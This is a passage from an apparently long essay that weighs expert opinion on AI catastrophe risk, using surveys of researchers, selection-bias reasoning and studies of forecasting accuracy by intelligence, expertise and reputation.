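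Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The readings also took less than five minutes, which is too short to give someone real knowledge of a subject.

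Kestin and Soares tested the effect of a longer argument. Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Kestin questioned him. Eighty-nine of the roughly 180 people present estimated AI risk both before and after the talk. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments were no more worried than people who knew less. But the audience had chosen to attend, and their median estimate was already around 50% before the talk, so it's hard to generalize from them to other people. There was also no comparison group, and some of the newcomers may just have been agreeing with the speaker. The results show that an hour of argument can raise beginners' estimates, but not whether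 the increase lasts or makes the estimates more accurate.

Better data could separate the two explanations. Researchers could test the same young AI scientists every year to see whether knowledge or worry rises first. They could also randomly assign scientists to a full course on AI safety, including the best sceptical arguments, or a course on something else, and question both groups again a year later. If the safety course made people more worried, knowledge would be causing at least some of the concern. Either study should test knowledge directly instead of asking people to rate their own familiarity, as Field did, and the test should cover the sceptics' literature too. Recalculating Field's correlation without the safety researchers would be a simpler start.

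Even a clear finding that more expert people are more worried would not show that their worry is justified, because people can become more worried by learning mistaken arguments as well as sound ones.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Credentials can't settle the question among the most eminent researchers, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for closely related work but disagree widely about the risk. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction from loss of control at 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. Hinton has said that he personally thinks the risk is above 50% but quotes 10–20% to allow for the opinions of people who think it is lower, which explains his two figures.

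Hinton's main reason for worrying is that less intelligent beings have very rarely controlled more intelligent ones, and that gaining more control would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Bengio shares that concern, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that doesn't act on goals of its own. LeCun believes that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because they don't understand the physical world. He also thinks that wanting to dominate has nothing to do with being intelligent, and that engineers will be able to build safe objectives into future systems. In 2026 he said he wasn't worried "at all", which suggests that recent progress hasn't changed his mind.

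Using 50% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and 0.01% for LeCun, the ordinary average is 23%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, a common method for combining probabilities, gives about 3%. The combined estimate therefore depends more on the averaging method than on anything we could learn from the award.

Further honours don't settle whether more expert people are more worried. Bengio is the world's most cited living scientist, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but citations made almost no difference to how worried the thousands of AI authors were.

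Mathematicians are also divided. Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who founded an AI safety institute, predicted in July 2026 that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Sergiu Klainerman, known for his work on the stability of black holes, calls that prediction irresponsible in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), along with predictions that AI will soon kill everyone. He accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics, but argues that AI systems improve only towards objectives that people give them, whereas the great changes in science came from inventing new concepts. He compares self-improving AI with artificial life, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but nobody can assemble them into a working cell.

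Klainerman objects mainly to the idea of an intelligence explosion. An AI system might be dangerous without being able to discover general relativity, so he could be right about creativity but wrong about the danger. He also holds that reality extends beyond the physical world, and doubts that the human mind reduces to the workings of the brain. These are philosophical positions, and his expertise in differential equations gives him no special authority on them.

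### Selection by conclusion

The safety leaders' median of 25% is a clear example of selection by conclusion, in which people enter a group because they already hold the belief that somebody later polls them on. Bayes' rule shows how little such a poll can reveal:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the danger is serious ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. A thousand able people look into the question, and 60% of them will conclude that the danger is serious if it is, compared with 20% if it isn't. Everyone who is convinced takes a job in AI safety, and nobody else does. A pollster then finds that everyone in AI safety believes the danger is serious. The poll would have had this result whether or not they were right, so it isn't evidence either way, and the listener should stay at 10%.

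If the pollster had instead picked one of the original thousand at random, and that person was convinced, the ratio would have been 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The odds would have gone from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability from 10% to 25%. The same person, with the same credentials and opinion, could be questioned in both cases, and the only difference would be how the pollster came to ask them.

In real fields, people also join for the salary or the interesting problems, and some change their minds later. If 95% of the field would be convinced if the danger were serious, and 90% if it weren't, the poll would raise the listener's estimate that the danger is serious from 10% to only about 10.5%.

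Selection bias is milder among AI researchers in general, and it probably runs in the opposite direction. People who think AI will end in disaster have a reason to choose another career, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The AI authors' median may therefore be somewhat too low, while similar selection likely makes the safety leaders' median too high.

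### Who joins and who changes their mind

Defenders of the argument from expertise can reasonably reply that the number of people who joined the field is informative even if the opinions inside it aren't. In the example, 600 of the thousand would join if the danger were serious and only 200 if it weren't. Anyone who could count them would know almost for certain whether the danger was serious, but only if the thousand decided independently, which people who read the same books and talk to each other don't do.

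About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, but nobody knows how many able people considered the arguments and turned away. The number who joined also depends on how much money funders were offering. The survey of AI authors is better evidence because Grace and colleagues started from a list of everyone who had published at certain venues, whatever they believed. Well over half of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. To judge how strongly this suggests that the danger is serious, a reader would still need to estimate how many would have given that answer if it weren't. The result should impress a reader who expected researchers to dismiss the idea much more than one who thinks they would give 5% to almost anything frightening.

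People who change their minds against their own interests are also informative, because they had a reason to resist. Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers on neural networks and gained little by deciding that the results might be catastrophic. If 10% of such researchers would accept the warning when it was true and 2% when it was false, finding that a researcher picked at random had accepted it would multiply the odds that it was true by five. But journalists seek out converts, so the researchers we hear about are not a random sample. A fair count would start with a fixed list of eminent researchers from, say, 2015, and record how many had since become more worried, become less worried, or hadn't changed.

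It can also be hard to tell where someone's interest lies. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to warn the public, which seems to go against his interest, but Klainerman notes that his posts got more than 170 million views within days. Klainerman also finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement while racing to build the technology. Some critics regard such warnings as a way to advertise how powerful the companies' products are. Staff at an AI safety organisation have an interest in staying worried, since they may have to look for another job if they stop. Those who do stop should count just as much as Hinton and Bengio do, but they are harder to find because few newspapers want to interview someone who used to be afraid of AI.

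## Intelligence and forecasting accuracy

Even if expertise doesn't reliably make people more worried about AI, credentials would matter if more able people made more accurate forecasts. People with higher general intelligence do forecast more accurately over periods of a few months. Their advantage is small among well-educated volunteers and much larger among ordinary internet users.

### The Good Judgment Project's volunteers

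The Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers intelligence tests before they started forecasting. Mellers and colleagues analysed the results for 743 people, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions between September 2011 and April 2013. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between early January and 1 April 2012. The volunteers' average Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every outcome the same probability.

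Some volunteers were consistently better than others. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. On the remaining questions, the two groups still differed by more than half a standard deviation, so luck can't explain most of the original gap. The table shows what went with accuracy. (The signs are reversed, so that a positive number means better forecasts.)

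| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of predictions per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Matrix reasoning test (abstract patterns) | 0.23 |
| Intelligence tests combined | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge quizzes combined | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Trick questions with an obvious wrong answer | 0.15 |
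| Questionnaire on open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy (0.22 squared). If two volunteers were picked at random, the one with the higher intelligence score would be the better forecaster about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even a volunteer who scored two standard deviations above the group's average on intelligence would beat one with an average score only about 63% of the time.

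The researchers assigned training and teamwork at random, so these probably caused the improvements associated with them. If about half the volunteers were trained, a correlation of 0.17 means that trained volunteers forecast better than untrained ones by about a third of a standard deviation. An untrained volunteer would have to be about one and a half standard deviations more intelligent to match a trained volunteer's expected accuracy. A volunteer working alone would have to be nearly three standard deviations more intelligent to match the expected accuracy of one on a team.

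The strongest predictor was how often people revised their forecasts. Most volunteers rarely did, and the average was 1.58 predictions per question. Scores were averages over days, so revising a forecast after relevant news improved the score for the remaining days. More intelligent volunteers revised slightly more often, which explains part of their advantage, but they were still more accurate when the researchers counted only each person's first forecast. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* also lists frequent small revisions among the best signs of a good forecaster, along with logically consistent forecasts and fine distinctions between probabilities.

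Intelligence predicted accuracy less well as the tournament went on. The matrix test correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions to close and 0.10 on the last 50, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Practice may have made up for lower ability. The volunteers saw their Brier scores throughout the tournament and attempted 121 questions on average, so the less intelligent ones had many chances to learn from their mistakes. The later questions may also have differed in a way that made reasoning ability less useful. If practice explains the drop, the 0.22 correlation is the better guide to forecasts of AI catastrophe, because nobody has practiced making those with feedback.

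### How much range restriction hides

These volunteers were unusually able even for graduates. Almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and they averaged 2.10 correct answers on three of the trick questions, compared with 2.18 for MIT students. Their narrow range of ability must have weakened the correlation between intelligence and accuracy, and the standard correction for range restriction gives a rough idea of how much.

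The correction requires the spread of scores in the general population. The matrix test had 12 items, and the volunteers' scores had a standard deviation of 2.43. If every score from 0 to 12 were equally common among the public, the standard deviation would be about 3.7, or one and a half times as large. This is a generous assumption, since test scores usually cluster around the middle. With u = 1.5, the corrected correlation is

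0.23 × 1.5 / √(1 + 0.23² × (1.5² − 1)) = 0.33

With a correlation of 0.33, the one of two people with the higher test score would be the better forecaster about 61% of the time. A 12-item test measures reasoning ability imprecisely, and luck affects the accuracy scores somewhat. Correcting for both would raise the correlation to just under 0.4.

The formula applies only roughly here, because these people had mostly selected themselves through their interest in world politics. The researchers also left out the superforecasters, but including them didn't change the results.

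The corrected figure is the right one for comparing people working on AI risk with the general public, but not for choosing between two eminent scientists.

### Intelligence compared with a track record

Intelligence is most useful for predicting a person's accuracy when nothing is known about their earlier forecasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, measured how quickly a track record becomes more useful than intelligence. They studied a later tournament for US intelligence agencies, in which 326 volunteers answered some or all of 188 questions in 2018. The questions stayed open for 68 days on average. Intelligence correlated with accuracy at 0.20 to 0.22, depending on the measure of accuracy, almost exactly what Mellers and colleagues had found.

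The researchers then combined intelligence with education, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence, age and gender. Together these explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Education contributed about 6 of the 14 percentage points and intelligence about 3.

The result for education didn't hold up when the researchers repeated the study in 2019 with 547 paid online workers. Education did not predict accuracy, while intelligence contributed 6 of the 11 percentage points that the traits explained. Only 11% of the workers, about 60 people, had a degree, which makes any benefit from education harder to detect, but that is enough people to reveal a large one. Scores on a number-series test, in which people work out how a sequence continues, correlated with accuracy at 0.30.

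To test track records, the researchers estimated each volunteer's skill after the first 10 questions had resolved, then after 20, and so on up to 80, and used each estimate to predict accuracy on the remaining questions. After about 20 questions, past performance predicted accuracy better than the personal traits did. Early on, the most useful measure of past performance was the number of forecasts a volunteer had made. Past accuracy became the best predictor after about 40 questions.

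After 80 questions, the full model explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters when it used the best of three measures of past accuracy, which adjusted for the difficulty of each question and the timing of each forecast. With the simplest measure, it explained only 34%. Himmelstein and colleagues also ran a harder test, fitting their models to some questions and predicting people's accuracy on others.

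| Information used | Correlation with accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Personal traits only | 0.22 |
| Past performance only | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.39 |

Adding intelligence and the other traits to a forecaster's track record didn't improve the researchers' predictions of that person's accuracy. But traits were almost as good as a track record for deciding whose forecasts should count most in a crowd average. Weighting every volunteer equally gave a Brier score of 0.271. Weighting them by their traits improved it to 0.239, and weighting them by past performance improved it to 0.238. Traits probably did almost as well because averaging already cancels out many individual errors, so a rough way of reducing the weakest forecasters' influence captures most of the benefit.

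Listeners seldom have even 20 scored forecasts from someone who warns about AI or dismisses the danger. Premise 2 is most useful in this situation, but traits are weak evidence, so a listener should be ready to drop the premise when a forecasting record becomes available.

### A one-hour test of forecasting ability

Himmelstein later led a team that developed a test to find good forecasters without a long tournament. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes an hour and explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy. The 75% can't be attributed to intelligence alone, because the test includes real forecasting questions, and people who do well on some of these tend to do well on others. A newsletter post by a Good Judgment Project participant, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that an earlier version explained more than 60% of the variance with forecasting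 questions included, and that the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%.

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of how well cognitive tests predict forecasting accuracy. In the first, 170 people recruited through Facebook completed about 100 minutes of tests and forecast 15 quantities in economics, politics and entertainment. They gave a range of values for each quantity on a future date, rather than the probability of an event, and were scored on how far those values were from the true one. Test results correlated with accuracy at about 0.7. In the second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was 0.67, which means that the person with the higher test score in a pair is the better forecaster about 73% of the time.

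This correlation is three times as large as the one in the Good Judgment Project, partly because this study didn't require a degree and so had less range restriction. Range restriction can't explain the whole difference, because correcting for it raises 0.22 to 0.67 only if test scores in the general population are four times as spread out as the project volunteers' scores. This study also used a longer and more varied set of tests, which measured ability more precisely, and several of the tasks closely resembled forecasting. Forecasters in the project's tournament could choose their questions and revise their answers for months, so effort had more chance to affect their results.

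Another reason is that the tests were better at identifying bad forecasters than good ones. One of the most informative tasks took only two or three minutes and tested for denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number. Scores on this task alone correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.5. People who make that mistake will probably forecast badly, but those who avoid it are not necessarily good forecasters. People who rush through online surveys would do badly on both the tests and the forecasts, which may have strengthened the correlation.

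The top 20% of people who took the Forecasting Proficiency Test forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But about a third of the superforecasters who took the test didn't score in the top quarter.

Applying these correlations to people working on AI risk takes some guesswork. If their average IQ is 125, in the middle of the estimates for LessWrong readers, the corrected correlation of 0.33 from the Good Judgment Project would put a typical person in the field at about the 71st percentile of the public for short-range accuracy. A correlation of 0.67 would put them at about the 87th. The second estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that intelligence helps as much at the top of the range as at the bottom.

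Two skills predicted accuracy even when the researchers controlled for general intelligence: base rate sensitivity, which is giving base rates their proper weight, and Bayesian reasoning, which is revising a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Both partly overlap with general ability. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* lists studies in which people with better numeracy or working memory did better at Bayesian problems. But a highly intelligent person can lack these skills, and a prize in mathematics or computer science doesn't show that the winner has them.

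### Predicting one's own lifespan

The tournament forecasts concerned the next few months. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, studied much longer-term forecasts that 3,946 people in England aged over 50 made about themselves. Between 2002 and 2019, interviewers repeatedly asked them for the probability that they would live to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared their answers with official life tables, which give death rates at each age.

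More intelligent people made predictions about their own lifespan that were closer to life tables. Each additional standard deviation of IQ was associated with errors nearly 20% smaller (Dolan 2025, *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*). The least intelligent 2.5% of people made errors more than twice as large as those of the most intelligent 2.5% (Neuroscience News, *Smarter Minds Predict Better*). Less intelligent people erred in both directions, although Dawson had expected them to be too optimistic. Their answers also varied more from one interview to the next.

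Dawson used genetic data to check whether intelligence itself made people's answers more accurate. Children inherit gene variants from their parents partly by chance, so having more of the variants associated with high IQ is a little like being randomly assigned higher intelligence in an experiment. People with more of these variants also gave more accurate answers. This makes it less likely that something like a wealthier childhood explains the original result, although the method can't rule out every other explanation.

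The study's main weakness is that Dawson compared people's estimates with statistical tables, not with when they died. Someone with good private reasons to expect an early death might have been right but counted as wrong. Dawson controlled for health and lifestyle, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it. The study therefore measures how well people know and use a base rate more than how well they foresee events. No such table exists for AI catastrophe, so this advantage may not carry over. Dawson sees no reason why the result wouldn't hold for other probability tasks, but told Dolan, "I have no evidence for this."

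### Partisan reasoning among able people

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued that intelligence tests miss much of what makes people rational. One reason, as Yagudin, Grilo and Leech explain in *Good judgment* (2023), is that these tests tell people to do their best, whereas much everyday thinking is automatic. Life expectancy isn't a partisan issue, and forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, but many people who discuss AI risk have careers and friendships that depend on one answer.

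The evidence for Stanovich's general claim is mixed. He and two colleagues built a long test of rational thinking that covers about 20 skills and common errors. Scores on the test correlated at 0.695 with a measure similar to IQ, so intelligence accounts for almost half the variation in scores on a test designed to measure something else. Yagudin and colleagues found no evidence that the test predicts important outcomes better than IQ does.

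Stanovich's case is stronger for myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes. In one of his experiments with Richard West, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to let Germany ban an equally dangerous American car. Students with high SAT scores were about as biased as those with lower scores. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed such experiments in 2013, in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, and concluded that the bias has very little relation to intelligence.

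Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, suggested that ability can make partisan reasoning worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues asked about 1,100 American adults to interpret the results of an invented study. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream apparently did harm, since 75% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Someone who compared only 223 with 107 would think it worked.

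Highly numerate people were more likely to get this right. Other participants saw the same kind of table, but presented as data on whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan's explanation is that able people use their ability selectively. They stop at the obvious reading if it suits them, but if it doesn't, they do the arithmetic and find the mistake.

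Later research has not consistently supported the claim that numerate people are more biased. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested it in 2023 with a large sample chosen to represent American adults and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The original gap could also be partly an effect of the task, because people who can't do the arithmetic will often get the answer wrong whether or not it suits their politics, which leaves less room for politics to affect their answers.

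The failure to replicate is a reason to doubt that ability makes people more partisan, but it doesn't show that ability protects them from partisanship. Cleverness is therefore no reason to distrust people working on AI risk, or to assume that they have overcome their own biases. The same goes for LeCun and other sceptics, some of whom have spent their careers building AI. None of these experiments was about AI, and beliefs about extinction may be easier or harder to change than beliefs about guns.

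The tournament results are limited evidence about the accuracy of public warnings. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project saw their scores regularly, and leader boards displayed the best forecasters in each group. They had a reason to put accuracy ahead of loyalty, and many questions were about countries in which they had no personal stake. A researcher who gives an interviewer a probability of extinction gets no score, and the number may please or upset colleagues. High intelligence could therefore go with good forecasting in tournaments but do much less for the accuracy of public warnings.

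### From months to decades

None of the questions that Mellers and colleagues studied stayed open much longer than a year, and nobody has shown that intelligence is as strongly linked to accuracy over ten years or more, or for an event that has never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments on longer-range questions, including a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists how short-range accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years among the questions the institute hopes to answer once forecasts for 2030 resolve.

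The link between intelligence and accuracy could weaken on long-range questions, because events further ahead depend more on things nobody can know yet, so luck accounts for a larger share of the differences in people's forecasting scores. Suppose intelligence correlates with accuracy at 0.33 on short-range questions, and that on long-range questions luck makes the variance of the scores four times as large without changing how much intelligence helps. The correlation would fall by half, to about 0.17, and the more intelligent of two people would forecast more accurately only about 55% of the time.

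## Subject knowledge, professional standing and accuracy

Listeners are more likely to be impressed by AI experts' knowledge or professional standing than by their intelligence test scores, which few have seen. Premise 2 should therefore also be tested for knowledge and standing. Knowledge helps forecasters in some fields, but in politics additional knowledge seems to stop helping beyond a fairly low level. Professional standing only weakly predicts how accurate someone's forecasts are.

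### Tetlock's political experts

In the late 1980s Philip Tetlock, who later led the Good Judgment Project with Mellers, began asking people who analysed politics and economics for a living to forecast events. By his own account in *Who is good?*, 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made almost 28,000 predictions. The study ran for nearly 20 years, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

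Questions typically had three possible outcomes. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Forecasters divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was, and Tetlock scored them on calibration and discrimination.

The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. Simple rules that extended the recent trend beat the average expert, and formal statistical models did better still. But simple rules based on how often each outcome had occurred in the recent past did worse than random guessing.

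Experts forecasting in their own speciality were no more accurate than people Tetlock called "dilettantes". The research consultancy Arb checked his book for *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found that the dilettantes were experts with doctorates who were forecasting outside their precise area. Tetlock doesn't define the word until the last appendix, and many readers have taken it to mean well-informed amateurs. Both groups did far better than undergraduates. The result therefore suggests that specialists have little advantage over other highly educated people who follow the news, but it is weak evidence of how experts compare with the public.

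Experts overestimated the chances of rare events, and of change in general, by more than dilettantes did, according to a chapter summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory. One possible reason is that someone who knows a country well can think of more ways for its government to fall. People who have spent years on AI risk can describe many routes to catastrophe, and may overestimate its probability for the same reason.

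Degrees and years of experience made little difference to accuracy. Left-wing and right-wing experts did about equally well, and moderates did somewhat better than extremists. Famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones, and those who most overestimated their own accuracy tended to attract the most media attention.

The best predictor of accurate forecasts was style of thought. Tetlock found that "foxes", who combined ideas from several sources and admitted doubt more readily, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who confidently explained most events with a single theory. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs got −0.025 on a score combining calibration and discrimination, worse than the −0.01 for random guessing. By this standard, a listener should be wary of anyone who derives a confident forecast about AI from one principle, whether the forecast is extinction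 or safety.

### The dart-throwing chimp

The average expert predicted slightly better than random guessing, and the foxes did better still. The popular version of these findings, however, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) describes it, is that top pundits predict no better than a chimp throwing darts, which is a vivid name for random guessing.

An expert who scores close to the chimp may still have real knowledge, because overconfidence can cancel out its effect on the score. Suppose an expert picks the right one of three outcomes 55% of the time, when guessing would succeed 33% of the time. If the expert always gives the favourite 80% and the other two 10% each, the average Brier score will be 0.69, slightly worse than the 0.67 the chimp gets by giving each outcome a third. If the expert had given the favourite 55% and split the rest evenly, the score would have been 0.60. This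 expert's view of which outcome is most likely is useful, but the stated confidence is too high to rely on.

The choice of questions also made the experts look worse. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), pointed out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that a typical expert would consider "dumb". The study therefore didn't test experts where their field had reached a solid consensus, which is where they have the biggest advantage over the public. Caplan later complained on Econlib (2007) that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". A chimp choosing at random will pick the right range for economic growth a third of the time, but would do terribly if it had to name a figure.

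Tetlock rejects the popular reading of his work, that experts can be ignored. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he said that completely ignoring them would be "dangerous". This is a good defence of experts in general, but it doesn't help much with AI catastrophe, because experts have no consensus on that.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

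Another popular claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts, even though the analysts could read classified information. David Ignatius first reported it in his November 2013 Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*, attributing it to an unnamed participant in the project.

People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the forecasting tournament for the US government, and his colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts traded contracts that paid out if an event happened and the price served as the group's probability. On 139 questions from 2013–14, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. The study can't be the whole basis for Ignatius's column, because fewer than a fifth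 of those questions had closed when the column appeared. Two staff members of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say they don't know what Ignatius saw.

The study's forecasts came from a pool of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, and it didn't test the superforecasters separately. Some of the project's researchers later described the result as a victory for superforecasters, and the company's website used similarly loose wording until critics pointed it out. AI Impacts quotes a more accurate description, that the whole project beat the analysts' market by "25 or 30 percent".

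The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The analysts used a prediction market that apparently had little trading, which tends to make prices less accurate. The volunteers stated probabilities. An algorithm then gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better psychological test results, and pushed the weighted average towards 0% or 100%. Goldstein and colleagues chose this algorithm after seeing how about twenty algorithms had performed, though several others came within 2% of it. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. When the volunteers also used a market, their advantage was about 10%, according to Yagudin and colleagues. Much of the 34.7% may therefore be due to the algorithm.

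It isn't clear how expert the analysts were on the questions they answered. They chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, adds that the market attracted a small, self-selected group who liked making numerical forecasts and may have been better at it than their colleagues. In the data Mandel reanalysed, five analysts working alone were about as accurate as the market. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, also found that analysts forecast well. They extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could convert 2,013 of them into numbers. These showed very good calibration and discrimination, and if anything the analysts were underconfident.

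The claim could still be roughly true. A year after Goldstein's comparison, the project ran a market for superforecasters only, and it was about as accurate as the winning algorithm. If the same had been true a year earlier, the superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market by about a third. But nobody has published a direct comparison.

Arb searched for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well, and an unpublished extension gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%. Because the forecasters had no professional background in the subject, this suggests that practice at forecasting can make up for missing knowledge, though it doesn't show that knowledge is useless.

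### Forecasts of COVID-19

An epidemic tests subject knowledge better than a general tournament does, because it is clearer who the experts are. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults in April 2020 to estimate four quantities for the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, with 19 epidemiologists. The researchers also identified the quarter of the lay people who scored highest on a numeracy test, which helps to separate knowledge of disease from skill with numbers.

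| Median forecast | Experts | Numerate lay people | All lay people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | about 4.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | about 11.8 |

The experts were closest on every question but were still badly overconfident. For each question, everyone gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, the numerate lay people's 0.7 and the whole lay sample's 0.5.

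The experts' advantage was smallest on the number of deaths, which is the question closest to an ordinary forecast. Their typical error was a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.3 for numerate lay people, a difference that could just about be due to chance. They were much better on the death rate among infected people, but that was largely a fact about the virus that scientists were already measuring in April. The total number of deaths also depended on what the government and the public did over the next eight months, and expertise in disease was less help with that. (The four questions aren't independent tests, since the researchers calculated the number of infections from the number of deaths and the estimated death rate.)

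Other studies of epidemics found a similar pattern. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found that health workers predicted the pandemic better than other people but still seriously underestimated it. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) reviews two studies that compared groups of people with mathematical models during the pandemic. People tended to predict cases better than the models but deaths worse than the combined models. This was still true when the groups included only self-declared experts.

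### Forecasts of social change

Social scientists did less well than the pandemic experts. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) gave 86 teams of researchers and 802 members of the public more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. In May 2020 both groups forecast the next 12 months.

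The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four of the 12 measures and no better on the other eight. The researchers also compared the scientists' forecasts with three mechanical methods: repeating the historical average, extending a straight line, and assuming random changes like those in the past. The scientists beat all three methods on only one measure. In a second tournament that November, 120 teams forecast the next six months and beat all three on five measures.

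The first year of the COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually hard time to forecast social trends. The murder of George Floyd, shortly after the first forecasts, may also have changed attitudes to race in ways the teams could hardly have foreseen. But an AI catastrophe would also be an abrupt break with the past, so the teams' difficulties seem relevant to forecasting one.

Teams that included people who had published research on the measure they were forecasting were more accurate than others, but publications accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Experience of forecasting competitions accounted for about 1%. The scientists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Teams that analysed the historical data did better than the public, but teams that relied on theory or intuition alone did not. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones.

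### Reputation among colleagues

An outsider who can't judge experts directly might ask experts which of their peers they respect. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this approach in *Expert Status and Performance* with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and related fields, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants rated how well they and everyone else in the room would do on questions about their field. They then answered between five and ten questions with known answers, discussed them, and answered again. The questions tested facts rather than forecasts, so they should have favoured people who knew a lot.

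The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. Self-ratings correlated with colleagues' ratings at 0.68 or more in every workshop, even where people had heard only each other's one-minute introductions. Colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience and, in some workshops, to those with more publications or better qualifications.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. With the signs reversed so that positive numbers mean highly rated people were more accurate, the correlations in the six workshops ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it. None was statistically significant, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a modest relationship. The combined correlation across all six was about 0.19 before discussion (95% interval roughly zero to 0.37) and 0.18 after it. Reputation may therefore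 predict accuracy about as well as intelligence did in the Good Judgment Project.

The group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as the most respected person's answer, and often much more accurate. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate experts is to test them. For AI, this suggests that asking many reasonably informed people is safer than asking the most admired scientist, as long as the group isn't made up of people who joined because they shared a conclusion.

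### When experience produces expertise

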